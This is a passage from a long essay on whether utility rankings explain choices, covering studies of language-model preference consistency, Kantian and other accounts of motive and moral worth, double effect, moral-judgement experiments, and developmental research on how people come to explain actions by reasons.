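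Chawla and colleagues could predict the choices better by supposing that a model switches between several rankings, each of them consistent. Predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the car dilemmas took the equivalent of almost five rankings, while predicting Gemma 4 31B's took only one. They suggest that models absorb the conflicting values of the many people who wrote their training data. This can't be the whole explanation, since OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five rankings when asked which of two cities had more people, and the answer to that question doesn't depend on anyone's values.

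Models that estimate what someone else would pay are inconsistent too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked about flights, flats and hotels. Suppose a model judges that the user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $260 for another. It should also judge that, if both flights cost the same, the user would accept the second instead of the first for a $40 discount. Ford and colleagues found large discrepancies between answers to the two kinds of question, even after averaging over repeated answers.

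Not every change of answer is a failure, however. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and saying that the money came from a gift card had the smallest. A person might sensibly choose a premium product as a treat, and Dietrich and List could explain this by saying that different properties matter in different contexts. It is harder to think of a good reason for the order of the options to matter.

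### From choices to other behaviour

If the fitted utilities describe goals, they should help us predict what a model does when it isn't choosing between A and B. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did, and these correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low.

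Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models being tested could have done better work, because when they were urged to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. They also took some account of consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred their work to work done with no outcome at stake only 40.5 per cent of the time.

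The utilities predicted one kind of behaviour very well and another not at all. By Dennett's standard, these models have something like preferences when they answer forced-choice questions, but we have little reason to say that they were trying to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models. They note that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings, and cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

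Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had more success with games in which a player's own payoff conflicts with the interests of the group or the environment. They estimated a language model's goals and its planner together. Its goals could involve its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It could also discount the future, look only one step ahead, repeat its last move or choose at random. Estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others, but preferences measured with standard economics tests did not consistently predict choices in the games.

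The triviality argument gives us reason to want this kind of evidence, because a utility function that only restated the moves in one game would be useless in the next. Abels and colleagues still had to choose which goals and which mistakes to allow. Their list of mistakes doesn't include systematically choosing the worst option, so they exclude anything like the second walker by assumption.

### Explaining a single answer

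In one question, Mazeika and colleagues ask a model whether it would prefer to save a child from a terminal illness or to save OpenAI's model weights from deletion. Suppose the model picks the child, and someone explains that the child's rescue has the higher utility. If the utilities fit the model's choices well, this explains the answer as part of a pattern, like Thoma's habit of drinking tea before important meetings. We still don't know what about the two outcomes led to the answer.

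The explanation is weaker when the utilities are close. If a model picks x over y 79 per cent of the time, it picks y in about two answers out of ten with the same utilities. The utilities explain why x wins most of the time, but not why a particular answer was x, since they would have been the same if it had been y. Chawla and colleagues also point out that a user sees only one answer, and if they are right that some models switch between rankings, the average ranking may not match the one behind that answer.

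To explain that answer, we need to find out what would have changed it. We could make the illness less serious, replace the child with an adult, or swap the options' labels. If the model picks whichever of the child and the weights is labelled A, the label explains both answers. The fitted utilities would show only that the model was indifferent.

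## Whether moral judgement needs the motive as well as the value of the outcome

Two explanations that predict the same behaviour can lead us to different moral judgements. In his *Groundwork* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers. The philosopher David Velleman presents the case as a contrast between two men. One gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers. The other would rather keep some of the money, but gives correct change solely because it would be wrong not to.

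Both men always give the right money, so a utility function that fits one of them fits the other. If we assign 5 to giving correct change and 2 to keeping back a coin, we predict what both will do. But Kant thought that only the reluctant man's action had what he called moral worth. Even people who reject Kant's ethics would probably think better of the reluctant man than of the one who wanted more customers.

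Kant's account of moral worth is hard to accept in full. In a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, he says it is much harder to tell whether someone acts from duty when he is also directly inclined to do the same thing. A third shopkeeper might be fond of his customers and enjoy treating them fairly. If fondness is all that moves him, Kant seems to deny that his actions have moral worth, which makes the grudging man look better than the kind one.

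Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits have more recently proposed that an action has moral worth when the agent's motivating reasons are the considerations that make it right. On this view, the kind shopkeeper's action has moral worth if he hands over the coin because it belongs to the customer. To apply this test, we need to know why giving correct change is right and why he gave it. We can't work out either by comparing 5 with 2.

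### Good acts and good agents

The man who wanted more customers may still have done the right thing. As East Carolina University's *About the Groundwork* explains, Kantians think an action can be right without having moral worth. They think even a wrong action can have moral worth, if the agent did it because she mistakenly thought it was her duty.

John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in *Utilitarianism* (1861), although he had a very different theory of what makes actions right. He wrote that saving someone from drowning is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or in hope of a reward. In his view, the motive affects our opinion of the rescuer.

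A critic, J. Llewelyn Davies, asked about a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea to torture him. Mill replied that this rescue is only the first step of a different and much worse act. He distinguished the tyrant's intention, which is what he sets out to do, from his motive, which is the feeling that makes him want to do it. In Mill's view, whether the act is right depends on the intention, and the motive matters only if it changes what the tyrant does. Both of Velleman's shopkeepers intend to give the customer her money, so Mill would say that their acts are equally right.

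In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon similarly separated the permissibility of an action from its meaning, which is the significance it has for the people involved, given the agent's reasons. Suppose Jess visits her father in intensive care only because she likes one of the nurses. Her visit is still permissible, but it will mean something different to her father if he finds out. Scanlon allowed some exceptions. For example, if an employer rejects an applicant out of racial prejudice, that reason can help to make the rejection impermissible.

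### Intended and foreseen deaths

Defenders of the doctrine of double effect give the agent's aims a larger role. They hold that an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life.

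The standard modern example compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. Suppose that each raid will certainly kill 100 civilians and has a 50 per cent chance of ending the war early, which would save 1,000 lives. The expected number of lives saved is the same for both:

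0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400

Many people still think only the tactical bomber acts permissibly. If they are right, the expected number of lives saved is not enough to determine what a pilot may do.

The doctrine permits a harm that an agent merely foresees only if the good effect is important enough, and on plausible versions the agent must also try to keep the harm small. A doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that she was only aiming to stop the pain.

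It can be hard to say which harms an agent intends. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. If they turned out to be alive after the surrender, his plan would still have worked, so perhaps their deaths are a side effect too. Warren Quinn replied that we should ask whether the agent deliberately involves people in something to further his purpose through their involvement. The terror bomber does this to the civilians even if he doesn't need them to die. The tactical bomber doesn't, because the factory would be just as useful a target if nobody lived near it.

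Our moral views may also affect what we call intended. Suppose a man saves a rare wildflower by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a worker. People may be more willing to say that he intended the death than if he had diverted the trolley to save five people. If so, they are basing their view of his intention partly on the moral judgement that his intention was supposed to explain.

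Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a different objection in 1991. In her example, a pilot asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He wants to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, so it would be very odd to reply that the answer depends on what he would intend by dropping the bombs, and that he should look inside himself to find out.

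Scanlon agreed that the pilot should look at the town. On his view, destroying a factory is a military advantage that can justify a raid that kills civilians, while frightening the population isn't. A raid with no military target is therefore impermissible whatever the pilot intends. If there is a factory and the raid is otherwise justified, a pilot who hopes to spread terror may drop the same bombs as his colleague. We can still criticise him for counting the children's deaths in favour of the raid.

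This explains the usual verdicts without making permission depend on the pilot's state of mind. His reasons still matter to moral judgement, because we need them to judge how he decided.

### Rewriting a moral theory as a ranking

Someone who wants to keep expected value at the centre of ethics might reply that we have been using the wrong values, and that the terror bomber's raid might score lower on a different ranking of outcomes. Philosophers call this approach consequentialising a theory. They take the theory's verdicts about which actions are permissible and look for a ranking of outcomes on which the permissible actions always come out best.

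In Bernard Williams's story of Jim, an army captain is about to kill twenty innocent people, but offers to spare nineteen of them if Jim kills the other one. On a theory that forbids killing even to prevent more killings, Jim must refuse. We can express this as a ranking in which, for Jim, "Jim kills one" is worse than "the captain kills twenty". The captain needs a different ranking, because he must not kill the twenty either. Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore allow rankings to vary with the agent, and argue that we can consequentialise every plausible moral theory.

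Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, examine how far this goes. They call a theory's verdicts on which actions are permissible its deontic content. Write [K] for the options available in situation K, and R(K) for the permissible ones. A ranking ≽ fits the theory if, in every situation,

R(K) = {x ∈ [K] : x ≽ y for every y ∈ [K]}

In other words, an option is permissible exactly when it ranks at least as high as everything else on offer.

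Some theories don't fit any ranking of this kind. One is the rule that the polite guest follows when she chooses her cake. Another is a relaxed form of utilitarianism, on which an option is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much welfare as each alternative. Take three options that produce 8, 10 and 11 units of welfare:

- If only 8 and 10 are available, both are permissible, so they must rank equally.
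- If only 10 and 11 are available, both are permissible, so they must rank equally too.
- If only 8 and 11 are available, 8 falls short of the required 8.8, so 11 must rank higher.

We can't consistently rank 8 level with 10, and 10 level with 11, but put 11 above 8.

As with the guest's slices of cake, we can avoid this problem by redescribing the options, so that "8 when the alternative is 10" and "8 when the alternative is 11" are different things. Dietrich and List show that this works for any set of verdicts if we include the whole situation in the description of each option, but the resulting ranking is only a long list of the verdicts we started with.

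### Same verdicts, different reasons

Even a ranking that we find without such tricks doesn't explain why an action is right. If someone says the shopkeeper should give correct change because it is the better option, we will still want to know what makes it better.

*The Deontic Primacy of Actions?*, a 2023 paper, cites William Paley, an eighteenth-century theologian who agreed with utilitarians about which actions were right but thought they were right because God commanded them. A secular utilitarian who accepted all of Paley's verdicts would agree with him that the shopkeeper should give correct change, and both could rank the shopkeeper's options identically. The utilitarian would say that giving correct change is right because it produces the most happiness, while Paley would say that it is right because God commands it, and that God commands it because he wants people to be happy.

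Dietrich and List find the same thing in ethical egoism, the view that we should each pursue our own interests. In one version, Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Bob's matters when Bob is. In the other, one thing matters whoever is choosing, namely the chooser's own welfare. Ann gets the same advice from both versions, and so does Bob. In the terms of Dietrich and List's earlier work, these are two reasons structures with the same deontic content.

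They compare this to a problem W. V. Quine raised about science, that two theories can fit all the same observations and still explain them differently. Dreier doesn't think the difference matters much when two moral theories agree on every verdict. That is reasonable if all we want from a theory is to know what to do. But a follower of Paley who lost his faith would have to find a new reason for giving correct change, while the secular utilitarian would not.

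The two theories can also differ about moral worth, even when they require the same action. Suppose one shopkeeper gives correct change because God commands it, and another because it makes people happier. If acting well means acting on the considerations that make the action right, then Paley should credit the first shopkeeper and the utilitarian should credit the second.

### Putting the motive into the outcome

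There is an obvious way to repair the expected-value account. If the motive matters, we can make it part of the outcome and give it a value:

| Outcome | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Correct change, from honesty | 10 |
| Correct change, to attract customers | 7 |
| Keeping back a coin | 0 |

The ranking now distinguishes Velleman's two shopkeepers. It isn't trivial either, since we have added only one feature and not the whole situation.

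One objection is that a shopkeeper doesn't have all these options. Someone who cares only about trade can decide whether to keep the coin, but he can't decide on the spot to return it from honesty, so his best available score is 7. For this reason, W. D. Ross argued that our duties concern what we do, not our motives for doing it. We can't tell the shopkeeper to achieve a score of 10, but we could still use that score to assess him, since we sometimes assess people for things they couldn't have used in deliberating.

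Using the table to explain the honest man's choice raises a more serious problem. If he gives correct change because that option scores 10, he is trying to bring about an outcome that includes his own honesty, and he seems more interested in his moral record than in the customer. Williams called this moral self-indulgence. An ordinary honest shopkeeper thinks that the coin belongs to the customer. That thought explains his choice, and the 10 records our approval of it.

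Giving honesty a value also lets us trade it against other things. In the table, honesty is worth 3 more than self-interest. Suppose the honest shopkeeper knows that if he cheats one customer and the town finds out, four of his rivals will be so ashamed of the trade that they become honest too. Each of them has one customer left to serve that day. He would lose 10 and they would gain 4 × 3 = 12, so by this calculation he should cheat, which Kant would certainly have rejected.

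We can block it by counting only the shopkeeper's own motives in his ranking. But then he should cheat today if that would lead him to act from honesty instead of calculation on four later occasions, so we also have to give priority to what he does now. People who consequentialise theories make these changes, but we know which changes to make only because we already know which verdicts we want.

The repair works better for the bombers, because a pilot can choose between attacking a factory and attacking a crowd. We could count each death that he uses as a means as heavily as six deaths that he merely foresees. The terror raid then scores 0.5 × 1,000 − 6 × 100 = −100, while the tactical raid still scores 400. The terror raid would need a more than 60 per cent chance of ending the war to score above zero. This fits Quinn's view that using people in this way needs a greater benefit to justify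 it, but isn't always forbidden. However, the six only measures how much worse we think it is to use people, so we would still need Quinn's reason, or another one, to explain why the pilot should multiply by it.

### Motives as evidence of future conduct

A consequentialist can accept all this and still deny that motives matter in themselves. Perhaps we care about them because they help us predict what people will do next.

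Suppose the self-interested shopkeeper could keep back £1 from a regular customer. There is a 10 per cent chance that she will notice and take her business elsewhere, which would cost him £50. His expected loss of £5 is more than the £1 he would gain, so he gives her the right change. When a tourist comes in who will leave town that evening, he has no future business to lose, so he keeps the pound. The honest man gives both customers the right change. So although the two men treat the regular customer the same way, we have a good practical reason to prefer the honest one.

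The bombers would also behave differently in other circumstances. If all the civilians went to the country for the weekend, the tactical bomber would be relieved and bomb the factory anyway, while the terror bomber would look for other civilians to bomb. The laws of war generally require an attacker to give civilians effective warning. A tactical bomber could often do this without defeating his purpose, but the terror bomber needs the civilians to stay where they are. Over a whole war, their different aims would probably lead to different numbers of deaths, even if they led to the same number in this raid.

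Some psychological research fits this account. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review evidence that people rely heavily on motives when they judge someone's character, and suggest that this helps them predict how the person will behave elsewhere. In one study they describe, people thought that a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his own likeness had a worse character than one who asked for a cash bonus, although they didn't judge either request to be wrong. In another, people disapproved of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they thought the killing was right. Mill and Scanlon would expect results like these, since they also judge an act separately from the person who does it.

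But prediction can't easily explain every case. Imagine that each of Velleman's shopkeepers is serving his last customer and will die in his sleep that night. There is nothing left to predict about either of them, yet the difference between them seems to remain. The consequentialist can say that judging motives is a useful habit, which we carry over to cases where it has no use. That may explain how we came to have the habit, but it doesn't show that we are forecasting when we admire the dying man's honesty.

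Even on this reply, we could predict how the self-interested shopkeeper would treat the tourist only because we knew why he had been honest with the regular customer. If we had relied on the figures of 5 and 2, we would have predicted wrongly. So even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to ask for the motive.

### Separating intention from outcome

Psychologists have tested how much people's moral judgements depend on what an agent had in mind. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind*, gave people short stories in four versions. In one story, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. She believes either that it is sugar or that it is poison, and it is in fact either sugar or poison. Depending on the version, she does harm on purpose, does harm by accident, tries to do harm and fails, or does no harm.

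People condemned agents who believed they were causing harm, even when nobody was harmed. Young and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains and found that the right temporoparietal junction, an area behind the right ear that helps us think about other people's beliefs, responded most strongly to these failed attempts. In a later experiment, *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, researchers used a weak electric current to suppress this area or the matching one on the left. People then gave more weight to what happened and less to what the agent believed.

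These results count against judging actions by their actual outcomes, but not against judging them by their expected value. If Grace believes the powder is poison, putting it in the coffee has a terrible expected value given her beliefs, even if things turn out well. To test whether the motive also matters, we have to keep the agent's beliefs fixed and change what she wants.

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, did this in a set of online experiments. In one of his eight scenarios, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. He asked separate groups of 160 people how wrong her behaviour was, whether it was permissible, how much blame she deserved, or how severely she should be punished. They answered on seven-point scales. He then worked out how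 much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained:

| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief mattered most throughout, as we would expect if people judge actions largely by the harm the agent expected. But desire also mattered, and its effect was largely independent of belief. If Jenny foresees the burn, she expects the same injury whether or not she wants it, yet people judged her more harshly when she wanted it. This is close to the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, and it affected judgements of permissibility as much as judgements of wrongness. Mill and Scanlon would have to say that people let their opinion of Jenny affect their opinion of what she did. A consequentialist might add that someone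 who wants to burn her partner will probably try again. Cushman's design can't rule out either explanation.

Blame and punishment seem to depend on something besides what was in the agent's mind. In a further experiment, Jenny's partner was always burned, but sometimes by a different piece of metal. People blamed Jenny less for a failed attempt when her partner was burned some other way than when nobody was hurt. Cushman thinks that we assess both the agent's mental state and who caused the harm, and that in the second assessment we clear Jenny if we find another cause.

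### Later tests

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, questioned part of this picture. They described two mothers, Anna and Beth, who each leave a two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns. Beth's is still standing where she left him. When 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers, most gave them identical ratings:

- 96 per cent for how permissible it was to leave the child
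- 89 per cent for how wrong it was
- 87 per cent for how blameworthy the mother was
- 64 per cent for how much punishment she deserved

So blame matched the pattern for wrongness, whereas Cushman had found that it matched the one for punishment. But Kneer and Machery varied only the outcome, so they didn't retest Cushman's results on belief and desire.

People who read only one of the stories did judge Anna more harshly than Beth. In another study by the same researchers, those who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent on average, while those who read about Beth put it at 47 per cent. Those who read about the drowning were also more likely to say that Anna should have realised how great the risk was. The outcome therefore seems to affect moral judgement partly by making the action look riskier, which lowers its expected value as the judge sees it.

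In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated a 2002 study by Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron, this time with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 people in the United States. Both groups judged actions that caused harm as a side effect to be more moral than actions that caused it directly, as people had in the original study.

People may not know that they are drawing this distinction. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, studied three principles: that harm is worse when it is caused by action rather than omission, when it involves physical contact, and when it is intended as a means rather than foreseen as a side effect. Participants rated a series of cases and then had to justify the differences between their ratings. They generally mentioned action and contact when these explained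 the difference, but not whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The agent's intention seems to have affected their ratings without being a reason they could give.

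## How people come to expect reasons: development, understanding and persuasion

People who can't state the principle behind their moral judgements usually still give a reason when asked, and they expect others to do the same. Psychologists disagree about where this expectation comes from. Some trace it to how infants make sense of movement, some to the stories children hear, and others to the need to win arguments. Each account could be right about a different part of the habit, but they make different predictions.

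### What infants expect

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then took the rectangle away. The infants then looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. Other infants had first watched the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. They looked about equally long at both paths.

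Infants usually look longer at what is new, so their interest in the old jump suggests that it surprised them. An analysis of about 20 years of infant studies, described by OneNeuro (2024), gives this reading some support. It found that different factors predicted how long infants looked at unexpected events and how long they looked at merely new ones.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that infants relate an action to a goal and to the obstacles in the way. On their view, a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching it in the circumstances. Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only where the chicken ends up, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of its mind. They think that infants start with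 explanations of the first kind, which don't require them to think that the agent wants anything.

Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, kept a barrier in place throughout to rule out the possibility that infants know only that things move in straight lines when nothing is in the way. Twenty infants watched a red ball with a face jump over tall barriers, always just high enough to clear them. They then watched it jump over a very low barrier, and looked for an average of 16.2 seconds when the jump was high and 11.4 seconds when it was low. Both paths were curved, and the high jump was the familiar one.

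This looks like a simple version of expected value. If we score an action by its reward minus its cost, two jumps that reach the same place bring the same reward, and the lower jump scores higher because it costs less. Five-year-olds can reason about both reward and cost. Suppose they see someone take a cracker rather than a cookie when both are equally close, but take the cookie when the cracker is further away. They work out that the person prefers crackers, but not enough to go much out of their way. We could represent this by giving the cracker a reward of 5, the cookie a reward of 4, and each extra step a cost of 1. The cracker then scores 1 higher than the cookie at equal distances and 1 lower when it is two steps further away.

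Young infants may not be able to predict that an agent will choose the better of two options. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020), in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, showed 24 ten-month-olds a character that always went to a banana instead of a strawberry. They then offered the character one banana on one side and three on the other. If the infants had expected it to prefer more bananas, they should have looked longer when it went to the single one, but they looked longer when it went to the three. In another experiment, the character could reach one banana by jumping a low wall or an identical banana by jumping a high one, and the infants showed no reliable surprise when it chose the high wall. By 14 months, infants do seem to expect the easier of two actions that achieve the same goal. In *Better Together*, they looked at the harder action for 10.3 seconds and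 at the easier one for 8.1.

The basic finding seems fairly secure, though the effect seems smaller than the early experiments suggested. In *Teleological Stance*, Wik (2021) combined 15 papers covering 1,020 infants and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations where the agent had first acted efficiently, and about zero in the control conditions, where it hadn't. Wik found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true effect may be smaller. He also concludes that infants stop expecting efficiency from an agent that has wasted effort, whereas the infants in Liu and Spelke's study expected it even then.

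An infant who expects the circle to take the shortest path is using the ideas of a goal and a cost, but doesn't yet need the idea of a motivating reason. People seem to use a version of the ideas of cost and reward before they can talk, so if they find explanations in these terms unsatisfying, it isn't because the ideas are unfamiliar.

### Facts first, minds later

In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) think small children first explain actions by citing facts that make the actions worth doing. For example, someone goes to the cafeteria because she needs to eat and there is food there. They call this pure teleology. It differs from Csibra and Gergely's account because it requires the goal to be good in some way. On Perner and colleagues' view, a child who explains an action is already giving a normative reason for it.

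The facts of a situation can't by themselves explain why someone makes a mistake. In the standard false-belief test, a boy called Max puts his chocolate in one place, and someone moves it while he is away. Children are then asked where Max will look for it. Those under about four name the place where the chocolate really is, which is where he has good reason to look if we ignore what he knows. Older children name the place where he left it. Perner and colleagues think older children still ask what there is reason to do, but from Max's perspective: if the chocolate were still where he left it, he would have reason to look there.

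If children understand what Max thinks by working out what would be true in a different situation, they should make the same mistakes about beliefs as they do about hypothetical situations. In one story, a mother puts sweets on a top shelf that her son can reach but her small daughter can't, and the boy takes them to his room. When asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead, most seven- and eight-year-olds say "in the girl's room", forgetting that she couldn't have reached them. In another version, the mother mistakes the boy for the girl, and children tend to give the same wrong answer when asked where the mother thinks the sweets are. If they were simply imagining themselves in the mother's place, they should have remembered that the shelf was too high for the girl.

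Another prediction has held up less well. If children have to learn about perspectives before they can understand either false beliefs or bad desires, they should come to understand both at about the same age. Perner and colleagues cite a game in which children could collect beads from a common store or steal them from another player. Children who passed a test like Max's stole two and a half times as often as those who failed. This fits the theory, since nobody can see one player's loss of her beads as good for everyone. But children who pass the test also tend to be older, and older children may be more competitive for other reasons.

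Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022) tested the prediction more directly in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* by asking children about characters who wanted something bad. Young children did better at reporting these desires than at reasoning about false beliefs, and found them no harder than harmless desires. Children who did well on desires were not more likely to do well on beliefs. The comparison between desires and beliefs isn't perfect, because repeating what a story said someone wanted may be easier than predicting where someone will look. Still, a child who could think only about what is good shouldn't find "he wanted to hurt her" as easy as "he wanted a drink".

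Findings from younger children also challenge teleology. Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* discusses an experiment in which 18-month-olds saw a man struggle to open an empty box. If he had watched someone move his toy out of the box, the children helped him open it. If he had been away during the move, they tended to fetch the toy from its new place instead. The experimenters concluded that toddlers already understand false beliefs. Defenders of teleology reply that a toddler might only be working out what would help the man.

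If tracking goals doesn't depend on thinking about minds, as Csibra and Gergely's version holds, autistic children who have trouble with false beliefs should have no trouble with goals. Nobody had tested this with the infants' task when Csibra and Gergely wrote. In 2007, Antonia Hamilton and colleagues found that autistic children who did badly on tests about beliefs could copy the goals of other people's actions as well as other children could. This supports their version, although copying a goal isn't quite the same as explaining an action by it.

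Csibra and Gergely also suggest that understanding minds gives children more ways to influence people. A child who knows only about goals and obstacles can change what her father does only by changing the obstacles. Once she knows that he acts on what he believes and wants, she can also inform him, promise him something or plead with him.

### What adults cite

The psychologist Bertram Malle has collected thousands of explanations from adults, and his theory starts from whether the person explaining a behaviour thinks it was intentional. If Jess trips on the hospital stairs, people cite a cause, such as a wet floor. If she goes to the hospital on purpose, they usually cite a belief (she thought her father was awake), a desire (she wanted to reassure him) or a valuing (she enjoys his company). Malle counts all three as reasons, although in the terms used so far, what Jess wanted to bring about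 is a goal.

Reasons are the most common way people explain intentional acts. Across five studies, with more than 700 people and 6,000 explanations, reasons made up about 80 per cent of the explanations people gave of their own actions and 60 per cent of those they gave of other people's. People also cite the history of someone's reasons, for example by saying that Jess's parents brought her up to visit the sick, or say what made the act possible, such as a neighbour's car.

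Most of these reasons were stated as plain facts. People say "Jane rang her husband because she was late" more often than "because she thought she was late". Perner and colleagues could take this as evidence that adults still explain actions by facts. But if we add "though she had no idea that she was late", her lateness no longer explains the call, so the speaker must have assumed that Jane knew. Perner and colleagues accept that an agent must know a fact before it can be her reason. The remaining disagreement is whether we think first of the fact or of her belief.

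In Malle's comparison of actors and observers, people cited reasons more often for their own actions than for other people's, and a larger share of those reasons were beliefs. This counts against the view that we explain other people's actions by the same public facts that guide our own, since we should then give the same kinds of explanation for both. Knowing less about other people doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Malle and colleagues found in 2007 that people cited no more reasons for the actions of close friends than for those of strangers. They did cite more when the experimenters told them to make the agent look good, almost as many as people cite for their own actions.

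Giving reasons for what someone did can help that person. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, summarise Malle's view that people explain behaviour both to find meaning in it and to manage their dealings with others. Someone who wants to understand Jess and someone who wants to defend her may both say that her father needed her, but only the person trying to understand her has to care whether that was why she went.

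The explanation "It scored 8 against 7" doesn't fit any of Malle's categories very well. It may summarise beliefs and desires, but a listener can't tell what they were. Malle's theory therefore predicts that people will find it an odd explanation of an intentional act, though the theory doesn't show that they would be right to.

### Learning from stories

Hutto (2007) observes in *The narrative practice hypothesis* that adults make sense of an intentional action by trying to decide which reason the person acted on. He thinks they learn to do this from stories. A child may understand wanting and believing without knowing how a desire and a belief combine to explain an action. In *Little Red Riding Hood*, the wolf puts on the grandmother's clothes because he wants to eat the girl, and the girl comes close because she thinks he is her grandmother. An adult reading the story aloud can ask why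 each character acted that way, and the child learns what sort of answer people expect.

Children do seem to take some time to learn to combine what someone wants with what he believes. In *Children's understanding of the subjectivity of intentions*, Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues (2025) told 246 children aged four to seven about a little pirate looking for treasure. In some stories, someone moved a coin from one island to another while he was away. The children then saw which island he reached and were asked whether he had gone there himself or the wind had blown him. If the coin had been moved and he reached its new island, the right answer was the wind, because he thought the coin was still on the other island. Children got this right reliably only from the age of about five or six, although they usually pass the test about Max at four. Hutto would expect this delay, but we would also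 expect it if the pirate problem simply has more steps.

To test Hutto's view against the others, we need to compare children of the same age who have heard different numbers of stories. Raymond Mar and colleagues reported in 2010 that preschoolers did better on tests of understanding other minds if their parents recognised more titles of children's books. This held after the researchers controlled for age, vocabulary and family income. But parents who know many children's books may also talk more about what people think and feel, which could explain the result.

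Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested deaf adults in Nicaragua. The older group had helped create a new sign language when it had few signs for mental states. They did worse on false-belief tests than people about ten years younger who had learned a richer version of the language, but they improved over the next two years as they picked up the missing signs. Age and a lifetime of watching other people act do not easily explain these results. The study shows that language matters, but the older signers could have learned from ordinary conversation, and Hutto's account requires that stories in particular make the difference.

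### Reasons as arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011, and at more length in their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, that reasoning evolved mainly for use with other people. We give reasons to justify ourselves and to persuade others, and we examine other people's reasons to decide whether to trust them. On this view, when someone asks why we acted, they are deciding what to think of us, and we are trying to influence their judgment.

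Mercier and Sperber predict that we will be lazy and biased when we produce reasons and more demanding when we judge other people's. If reasoning were mainly a way for each person to find the truth, we should be equally careful with both. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested this prediction in 2016. They asked people to solve logical problems and explain their answers. Later, they showed each participant what looked like other people's answers and explanations, but one of these was the participant's own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes before, and they were more likely to reject it if it was a bad one.

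Experiments with groups also give some support. In Wason's card problem, most people turn over the A but not the 3, which they also need to check. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9 per cent of students working alone solved a version of the problem, compared with about three quarters of small groups. In each successful group, someone presumably saw the answer first, but the others still had to recognise that the argument for it was good.

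Unlike the developmental accounts, this one explains why people ask for reasons even when they already know the goal and can predict what the agent will do. It explains less about curiosity. When a child asks why the moon is following the car, the question isn't about whether to trust someone. If people give reasons partly to look good, we also can't assume that the reasons they give are the ones they acted on.

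### Satisfying reasons that are not true

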